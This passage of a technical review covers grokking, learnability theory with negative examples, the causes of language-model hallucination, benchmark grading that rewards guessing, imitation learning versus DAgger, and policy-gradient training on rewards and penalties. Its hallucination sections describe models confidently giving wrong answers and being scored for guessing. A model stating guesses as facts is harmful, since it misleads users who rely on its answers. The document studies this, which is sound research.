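| 0.87 | 0.000033 | Memorised the training sums |
| 2.36 | 0.00012 | Grokked |
| 1.43 | 0.0012 | Learned the training sums, then lost them |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | Never fitted the training sums |

These networks had the same examples and the same loss function, so neither can explain why one memorised and another generalised.

Whether a network groks also depends on the task. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all twenty networks trained on modular multiplication grokked, but networks trained on sparse parity, the task with a few relevant bits, generalised at the same time as they memorised or earlier. The sparse parity networks also had larger weights at the end than when they first fitted the training data, so training had not replaced a memorised solution with one that had smaller weights.

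How the error reaches the hidden layers also affects whether a network generalizes. Backpropagation sends the error back through the network's own weights, while feedback alignment uses fixed random weights. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained with feedback alignment on modular addition fitted their training data but stayed near zero accuracy on new sums. The same happened when training kept the direction of each correction but discarded its size.

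Every training method that led to grokking in Sager's study produced the circle algorithm, but the methods spread it over different numbers of hidden units. Ordinary backpropagation effectively used about 154 of 256 units. Giving every unit a correction of equal size raised that number to 254. The more widely spread version coped better with the loss of units, while the concentrated version adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. Other settings can change the algorithm itself, according to earlier work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

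Models can also learn the algorithm without backpropagation. Sager and colleagues cite a kernel machine that groks modular arithmetic by repeatedly adjusting which input features its similarity measure compares.

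## What negative examples add in principle

A negative example is an item labelled as outside the category being learned, such as a sentence marked as false. Pretraining supplies no such labels, and wouldn't even if every web page were true and grammatical. Computer scientists have studied what can be learned with and without these labels since the 1960s, and have recently applied the results to language models.

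### Gold's model of learning from examples

In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a model of language learning that leaves out meaning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, restate it as a game. A language is any set of strings. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly picks one as the target. The adversary then presents strings from the target one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every string in the target eventually appears. After each string the learner names a candidate, without being told whether it is right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the target.

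Suppose every string consists only of the letter a. One candidate language contains all such strings. Each of the others contains only the strings up to some maximum length. If the longest example so far is aaa, the maximum may be three or ten letters, or there may be no maximum. More valid examples can't settle whether a maximum exists, because any finite set of strings fits both the unlimited language and some limited one.

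An adversary can use this to defeat any learner. It repeats the string *a* until the learner names the language with a maximum of one. The learner must eventually do so, or it would fail when that language is the target. The adversary then repeats *aa* until the learner names the language with a maximum of two, and continues with longer strings forever. The full sequence includes every string of *a*'s, so the target is the unlimited language, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often. A learner that always names the unlimited language would be right in this case, but it would fail whenever the target is any of the other languages.

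A single negative example, such as aaaa labeled as invalid, rules out the unlimited language and every language with a maximum of four or more. Three candidates remain, and valid examples will settle which one is right. If every string eventually gets a label, a learner can succeed on any countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, by always naming the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate earlier in the list than the correct one disagrees with it about some string, and the label on that string will eliminate the wrong candidate.

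Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a collection like this one from valid examples alone. The same is true of any collection that contains it, such as the regular languages, one of the simplest classes in computer science. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections a learner can identify. Roughly, each language must have a finite set of strings that are not all in any smaller language that is inside it and also in the collection. The unlimited language of a's has no such set. Finite collections always meet this condition, but few infinite ones do.

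### Producing valid strings without identifying the language

A chatbot has to produce valid sentences, but it doesn't have to identify the language they belong to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the first task is much easier than the second. For any countable collection of infinite languages, their algorithm receives only valid examples from the target language. After finitely many examples, it outputs only new strings from that language. The languages have to be infinite because the algorithm would otherwise run out of new strings.

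A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers as strings. One candidate contains all whole numbers, positive and negative. Each of the others contains every whole number from some lower limit upwards, for example from −5. As with the strings of a's, valid examples can't show whether there is a limit. But a learner that always outputs one more than the highest number it has seen will never be wrong. The general algorithm works similarly. It keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, each a subset of the one before, and generates strings from the last. Once the target is in the sequence, every later candidate is a subset of the target, so its strings are valid.

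The drawback is that the output may cover only a small part of the language. The learner in the example never outputs a negative number once it has seen a positive one. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a generator can avoid errors and still cover the whole language. They train it on more and more random samples from the target language. The generator is consistent if the probability that it can output an invalid string or a training example approaches zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string outside the training data approaches one.

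Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections, no generator in a broad class that includes next-token predictors can have both properties. In the example, a generator with breadth has to decide whether to include −1,000, and valid examples may never show whether it belongs. They also report that with negative examples, both properties are possible together for every countable collection. This fits the earlier argument about labels, since a learner that has identified the target can generate all of it.

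The trade-off is milder under a looser definition of breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a later algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that also uses only valid examples. For every countable collection, it covers at least half of the target and makes only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, and these may make up the other half.

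Panigrahi and colleagues studied generators that keep making errors forever, but at a limited rate. For any rate above zero, they constructed a collection of languages that some generator can handle at that error rate but none can handle at a lower one. These collections are all uncountable, which means they contain too many languages to put in a numbered list. The languages that computer programs can recognise are countable, because programs can be numbered, so the result does not set a minimum error rate for them.

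### Detecting false statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's model to hallucinations, the plausible, confident falsehoods that language models output. Here the strings are statements, and each candidate language is the set of statements true in one possible world. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would output any given statement. It must decide, in the limit, whether the model ever outputs a falsehood.

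They proved that a detector can do this from true statements alone if and only if a learner can identify the collection in Gold's sense. One direction is simple, because a learner that has identified the true world can check the model's outputs against it. For the other direction, the learner goes through a list of candidate worlds and runs the detector on each as if that world were a model. The learner rejects a candidate that lacks a true statement once that statement appears. A candidate that contains all the truths and some falsehoods never conflicts with a true statement, but the detector eventually flags it. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the true world.

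If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection. The procedure in the proof keeps a list of the statements labelled false so far and flags the model if it can output any of them. This lookup works because the theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a label. The theorem shows that the labels contain enough information, but it doesn't show that a detector could learn from a few thousand of them to recognise a new falsehood. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it could still work if some labels were wrong.

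The paper also mistakenly claims, in its main illustration, that no detector exists when the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner can find the largest number that divides all the examples so far and name its multiples. After 12 and 18 it names the multiples of 6, and if 4 then appears, it switches to the multiples of 2. It can switch only finitely many times and ends on the target, so by the paper's own theorem a detector does exist. The mistake doesn't affect the proofs. In this collection, a preference for the smallest language that fits makes negative examples unnecessary.

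The practical evidence is broadly in line with the theorems. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that existing detection techniques measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. They can therefore miss a falsehood that the model repeats however the user phrases the question. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on sentences labelled true or false. It clearly outperformed methods based on the language model's probabilities, but it also had access to the model's internal activity, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

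### From the theorems to neural networks

Karbasi and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why human feedback has been so useful in training language models. The theorems only loosely support this. Gold's learner has to succeed on every language in the collection, whatever order the adversary puts the examples in, whereas a network only has to learn the languages and facts it encounters. A network also has built-in biases towards some of the hypotheses that fit its data. In the modular addition networks, for example, weight decay favoured a general algorithm over memorised answers that fitted the training pairs equally well. A learner that favours small languages can identify every limited language of a's without negative examples, and fails only on the unlimited one. Because the theorems cover arbitrary collections, they can't show whether a network's biases suit its task.

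The frequency of examples can also replace labels. Suppose the learner knows that the unlimited language would produce a string of more than three letters half the time. If twenty random examples include no such string, the unlimited language is very unlikely, because it would produce a sample like that only about once in a million tries. Random sampling alone is not enough, however. Kalavasis and colleagues assume it but let the adversary make a valid string arbitrarily rare, so its absence proves little. Pretraining uses such absences when it lowers the probability of tokens that did not occur. They are informative about the spelling of a common word, since any accepted variant would have appeared, but not about an obscure person's birthday.

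How much a negative example rules out also depends on the learner's hypotheses. The label on aaaa eliminated so many candidates because every language on the list with a longer string also contained aaaa. If the list had included "every string except aaaa", the learner could have kept that candidate and treated the label as a single exception. A network penalised for one false sentence may likewise learn to avoid only that sentence. The theorems do not cover how far a correction spreads to other sentences, which depends on what the network treats as similar.

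### Why pretrained models hallucinate

Another line of theory deals with finite training data. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate at a certain rate even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues generalise the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They begin with an example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

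Their argument compares generating text with judging it. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text comes from a source without errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from that source and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

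error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those texts in the source. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies, and a small δ is a weak form of calibration.

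The model can misjudge an item by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. If it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, it must generate errors at least a tenth of the time, because each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the source, and δ is near zero, then about a tenth of its output must be texts it rejects. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this tenth, since each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest are errors. These two amounts of error add up, and the factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

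If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges all the valid items and none of the errors, so it gets half the test wrong. δ is zero because the model accepts nothing. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

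A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the training text badly, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. Its δ would be large, so the inequality would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope when the probabilities of all accepted texts are scaled up or down together. While δ is above zero, gradient descent can lower the loss by changing that scale. The error signal in pretraining therefore pushes a model towards calibrated guessing, and so towards confident errors about facts it has no way of knowing.

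For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the result takes a simpler form. The hallucination rate of a pretrained model should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability that the next item in a sample will be new from the share of items seen once so far. Facts seen once thus indicate how many facts the model has not seen at all, and those are the ones it has to guess. The exact theorem also subtracts

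(35 + 6 ln N)/√N

where N is the number of training examples. This is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, so the guarantee means little for small collections of facts.

Some other errors happen because the model represents the problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it receives the word in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

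Negative examples would not solve the problem of birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern. The test of validity already includes labelled errors for training, and a classifier still can't learn such facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares this to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. However many labelled photographs an algorithm receives, it can't predict a new pet's birthday. Labels were enough in Gold's model because every string eventually received one. For birthdays, that would mean labelling every possible date for every person.

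### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can output "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucinations as inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining, and attribute their persistence after later training largely to how developers grade models. Under ordinary grading, a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better whenever q is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

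OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51.

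Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the examiner requires. The average score for guessing is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

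The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment on four leading models of late 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Because the method relies on consistency, it would miss any falsehood that a model repeats, which is the weakness Ganesh and Shokri found in detectors. The paper also reports that GPT-5-mini, which had been abstaining on questions it could sometimes get right, became more accurate than o4-mini when the questions stated how answers would be scored.

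*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This is more direct evidence about training than the Nature experiment, which changed only the instructions and the scoring. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, architectures and training methods by benchmark scores. That is plausible, but none of these experiments measured how much those choices contribute to hallucinations.

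*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects Kalai and colleagues' emphasis on grading and argues that hallucination arises from the fundamental nature of generative language models. But Kalai and colleagues blame grading only for the persistence of hallucinations, and trace their origin to fitting a model to text. A 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues is a stronger challenge. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises it, no language model can match every computable function on all inputs, so none can be entirely free of hallucination. However, the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count only false answers, and they point out that a program with a fixed database and a calculator could avoid those by declining any question it can't answer with them.

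Such a program is far narrower than a chatbot, which has to judge for itself which questions it can answer. There is some evidence that language models can do this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2022 finding by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

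## Feedback on a learner's own outputs

In Gold's model, the learner receives labels on strings it did not choose. Pretraining is similar, because the model predicts the next token of a text it did not write. Training is on-policy when the model learns from outputs it has just produced. The difference matters most in tasks with many steps, where each output changes the inputs that follow.

### Compounding errors

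In one form of imitation training, engineers record an expert driver and train a program to steer a car as the expert did for each camera image. The expert stays near the middle of the road, so almost every image shows the road from there. Sooner or later the program steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge. It has few or no training examples of the view from the edge, so it is more likely to make another mistake there and drift further.

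Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road. Let ε be the program's error rate, meaning how often its action differs from the expert's, in situations that the expert reaches. Compared with the expert, the program's extra cost over the whole task is at most

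εT²

With an error rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, this limit is 25 wrong steps, half of the total. A simple case reaches the limit exactly. Suppose the program gets the first step wrong half the time and would make no errors on the rest of the expert's route, for an average error rate of 1%. If a wrong first step leaves it lost for the whole task, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the errors are spread evenly and the program still never recovers from one, the expected number is about 10.9.

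The same thing can happen in text. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it makes half a mistake on average over 50 items. When it has to predict from its own previous predictions instead, the formula for the example gives about 9.4 mistakes.

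The bound is much lower if the program has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Using ε for that error rate, the extra cost is at most

uεT

The recovery constant u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound is 1 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. On a mountain road where one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u could be as high as 50, and the bound would be 25 again. The figure of 0.5 therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. It also depends on an error rate that is harder to achieve, because a program that is wrong 1% of the time in the middle of the road may be wrong far more often at the edge.

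### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects corrections in the situations that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
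3. Engineers add these labels to the earlier data and retrain the learner on everything.
4. They repeat the second and third steps many times and keep the version that performs best in a validation test.

They proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one version of the learner has an extra cost of at most uεT plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate that any single version could achieve on all the situations collected. If the learner is too simple to handle both the middle and the edge of the road, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak.

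Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. The learner computed the steering from a weighted sum of the colours in the image. With imitation training, it kept falling off, and more laps by the human expert did not help because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of what to do there. DAgger supplied those examples, and Mario got much further.

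The gain was smaller in a third test, on handwritten words. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Letting it also use the previous letter raised accuracy to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger. The previous letter was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one had a limited effect.

In both games, the learner had an error signal under either method, but DAgger gave it errors from different situations. This resembles the role of coverage in Chang's experiments, except that here the learner's own behaviour determines which inputs the training data need to cover.

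Later theory is more favorable to copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyze how many demonstrations a learner needs to perform within a given margin of the expert. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner uses the same weights at every step, and that some setting of those weights reproduces the expert. If the learner trains with the log loss, the same loss as in pretraining, the demonstrations it needs grow only in proportion to T, the number of steps. If it has separate weights for each step, the number of demonstrations can grow with T².

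The two results are compatible because Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task. If that chance is 0.01, the extra cost over 50 steps is at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, even if the learner never recovers. The figure of 25 assumes an error rate of 0.01 at each step, which allows up to a 50% chance of at least one error.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks, once rewards were scaled to allow for length. Results on generated text were similar but less clear-cut. When experts vary their actions, as writers do, the number of demonstrations needed still grows with T² on some tasks. Foster and colleagues also expect that, in practice, copying is unstable and on-policy correction is useful, for reasons that current theory does not capture well. One reason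 may be that real learners often can't reproduce the expert. The kart program, with its single weighted sum, probably couldn't match a human driver exactly.

### The policy gradient

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in any situation. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, so the expert would have to say how to continue every half-finished and partly wrong proof the model writes. A verifier's task is easier because it only has to compare the final answer with a known solution.

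Let x be a problem, y a complete answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model writes y. The reward r(x, y) is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Reward training tries to maximise the average reward:

J = E[r(x, y)]

E stands for the average over the problems and the answers the model writes. For one problem, this average is the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one.

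Nobody can list every possible answer to compute the slope of J, but engineers can estimate it from a sample. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which gives

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The model writes some answers, and backpropagation computes how to change the weights to make each one more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the answer was right and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. Researchers call this method policy gradient, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

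When an answer is right, the update is the same as imitation training on the model's own text. A wrong answer reverses the update, which then penalizes every token in the answer, including those in correct steps. Training can separate good steps from bad ones only over many answers, because good steps occur more often in right answers.

### Measuring performance with pass@k

After reward training, researchers often let a model attempt each problem several times. pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they collect n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is

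1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Pass@1 measures how reliable a single answer is, while pass@k for large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. A model with a 5% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of only 5%, but its pass@64 is about 96%. A high pass@k can overstate what the model can solve, because a lucky final answer after faulty steps also counts as correct.

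### Training on right or wrong answers alone

J has one term for right answers and one for wrong answers, so researchers can train on either term separately. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the model wrote eight answers to each problem in a batch. One version learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. They call the second method negative reinforcement, though psychologists would call it punishment.

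They compared these versions with standard methods that use both kinds of answer, such as GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem. The table gives pass@k in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder contest for American school students:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 8 | AIME, k = 256 |
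|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards for right answers cut to a tenth | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

The version that was penalized for wrong answers but never rewarded for right ones gained more than twelve points in pass@1 on MATH. Zhu and colleagues report that penalties alone improved on the base model at every k up to 256. At k = 256, however, the two only tied on MATH and on AMC23, a third set of contest problems. On AIME, the penalized version solved two more problems than the base model at that k, a gain that looks large only because the contest has 30 problems.

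Rewarding right answers alone also raised pass@1. But as k increased, the model gained less from extra attempts, and it generally fell below the base model beyond k = 8, or as early as k = 4 on MATH. The model's answers had become less varied. Zhu and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy dropped quickly when the model trained on right answers and stayed close to the base model's level when it trained on wrong ones, with the standard methods in between.

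Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. The researchers switched this mode off for training and testing, so the model had a known ability that it was not using. With thinking on, its pass@1 on MATH was 94.5%. With thinking off, training with penalties alone raised pass@1 to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training with only rewards for right answers brought no improvement and significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

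### One step of each kind

The two kinds of training differ because of how they affect individual tokens. Let p be the probability of the token the model wrote, and q the probability of another token. In Zhu's analysis, a penalty changes the written token's score by −p(1 − p) and the other token's score by +pq, both multiplied by the learning rate. A reward makes the same changes with the signs reversed.

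Suppose the model is choosing between three tokens. The first leads to a wrong answer and has a probability of 0.5. The second and third both lead to right answers, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, one step has these effects:

| | First token (wrong) | Second token (right) | Third token (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Score changes if training penalises the first | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
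| Probability afterwards | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Score changes if training rewards the second | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Both steps make a right answer more likely. The penalty raises the probability of both good tokens, whereas the reward for the second token lowers the probability of the third, which is just as good. The second token is then more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. If this continues, the model ends up with one way of solving the problem, which is fine for pass@1 but means that further attempts add little.

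The reward lowers the third token's score only because the sample did not include that token. Rewarding it would have changed the three scores by −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16. Adding these changes to those for the second token gives −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10, the same as the penalty. In general, the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so raising one total lowers the other. If training could cover every possible answer, the two methods would have identical gradients. The difference in Zhu's experiments must therefore come from small samples and other practical details of training. Eight answers rarely include every good solution, and rewards make the missing ones less likely.

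Penalties also stop once the model no longer gets a problem wrong, but rewards continue to favour whichever right answers it happens to write.

### What penalties can change

A penalty raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability. In the example, the score of a fourth token with a probability of 0.001 would rise by only 0.0005. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that penalties refine what the model has already learned and do not introduce entirely new behaviours. Training removes wrong answers and moves their probability to others that pretraining had already made plausible. The result for Qwen3-4B fits this conclusion, because the model could already solve the problems in its other mode. Pass@k on these models cannot settle the wider question of whether reward training in general adds new skills.

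The penalty's size is also a drawback when the mistake is a token the model is confident in, because the penalty barely changes it. A token with a probability of 0.99 has its score lowered by 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a token at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues count this as a strength, because very probable tokens are often ordinary grammar that a wrong answer shares with right ones. In pretraining, a wrong token with a probability of 0.99 has its score lowered by 0.99, about a hundred times as much, which is possible because the text also supplies the right token.

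The version in the last row of the first table, which kept a small reward for right answers, matched or beat the penalty-only version at nearly every k. Training on wrong answers alone also made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, but training with the small reward did not. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before any reward training. A weaker model might have fewer good alternatives to shift probability to when its wrong answers are penalized.

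In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem this way: penalties show a model which answers to avoid but not which ones should become more likely instead. Their method reduces the risk in two ways. First, the penalty on an answer fades once training has made that answer less likely than it was under the original model. Second, the method multiplies each penalty by the share of the model's answers to the same problem that passed the verifier. If 4 out of 16 passed, each penalty shrinks to a quarter of its size, and if none passed, the model learns nothing from that problem.

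The method is designed for verifiers whose rejections are more trustworthy than their approvals. A program that fails a unit test, an automatic check on one input, definitely has a bug, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. Before any reward training, 21% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests of CodeContests, a set of programming problems, were wrong. On another set, TACO, 64.5% were wrong. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reward many faulty ones.

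On CodeContests, their method raised pass@512 from 51% to 67%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. But their method raised pass@1 only from the base model's 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, their method's pass@1 fell slightly below the base model's. GRPO was clearly better for a user who takes the first answer, and the penalties helped most when a separate check could pick the correct program out of hundreds.

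Xu and colleagues interpret the higher pass@512 as showing that the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. This goes further than Zhu's reading, and the figures can be explained without it. If training raises the chance of a correct program per attempt from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%, even though the model could write the program before training.

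### Which wrong answers are useful

Models can learn more from some wrong answers than from others. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that models quickly learn to avoid obvious errors, and that convincing ones are more useful. To obtain convincing errors, they trained a separate model with the usual reward reversed, so that it scored well if its answer was wrong but neatly formatted and well argued. They then further trained models that had already had reward training, using pairs of answers to raise the probability of a correct answer relative to a convincing wrong one.

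The benefit was small and varied between tests. Across seven tests, the average score rose by about 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for a smaller Qwen model and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores do not support the average improvement of 2.03% claimed in the abstract. Qwen2.5-7B improved by almost five points on school science questions but lost three and a half on graduate-level ones.

The comparison with ordinary wrong answers is more informative. When Di and colleagues used these in the pairs, the averages fell by 0.7, 4.4 and 0.6 points, which shows that adding negative examples can do harm. This is compatible with Zhu's results, because Di and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs, whereas Zhu's models received penalties on new answers throughout training.

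They also tried training without requiring the "wrong" answers to be wrong, so training made some correct answers less likely. The average score of a Qwen2.5-7B model with no earlier reward training fell from 33.3 to 27.0 on five mathematics tests. With the requirement in place, it rose to 34.5.

### Verifiers that reject right answers

A faulty verifier can cause the same mistake in reward training. In mathematics, the verifier is often a set of rules that compares the model's final answer with a stored solution. It may reject "x > 3" because the stored solution is written as "(3, ∞)", which means the same thing.

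Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often this happens. A small reasoning model wrote four answers to each of over 250,000 problems, and a widely used rule-based verifier rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two larger language models rechecked the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found only one that was wrong. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the answers the model wrote. The most common cause was ordinary words in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

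In reward training with the same verifier, about 20% of all answers were correct but rejected. For GRPO, one consequence is a loss of information. The method gives answer i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the verifier rejects all eight answers to a problem, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in training, the verifier found no correct answer for half of the problems, but the true share was 35% according to the language models that checked its work. If the verifier accepts some answers in a group and wrongly rejects others, training pushes the model away from correct solutions. Training on penalties alone would be especially vulnerable to these wrong rejections because it uses only the rejections.

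The team trained a small language model to give rejected answers a second check, which added about 6% to the resources needed for training. On the team's own test of problems with hard-to-verify answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% after training with the second check and 58.6% without it. On three standard tests, the scores differed by about a point or less, and the model trained without the second check did slightly better on one.

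A developer who uses unit tests thus has reason to rely on their rejections and distrust their approvals, but many of the answers that answer-matching rules reject are correct.

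## Whether reward training generalises better than imitation

Reward training makes a model better at the problems it practises, and developers hope the improvement will extend to other problems. One question is whether it carries over to changed tasks better than imitation training does. Another is whether the model gains abilities it lacked before. The answers may differ, because a model could apply an old skill to many new tasks without learning a new one.

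### Changed rules and changed pictures

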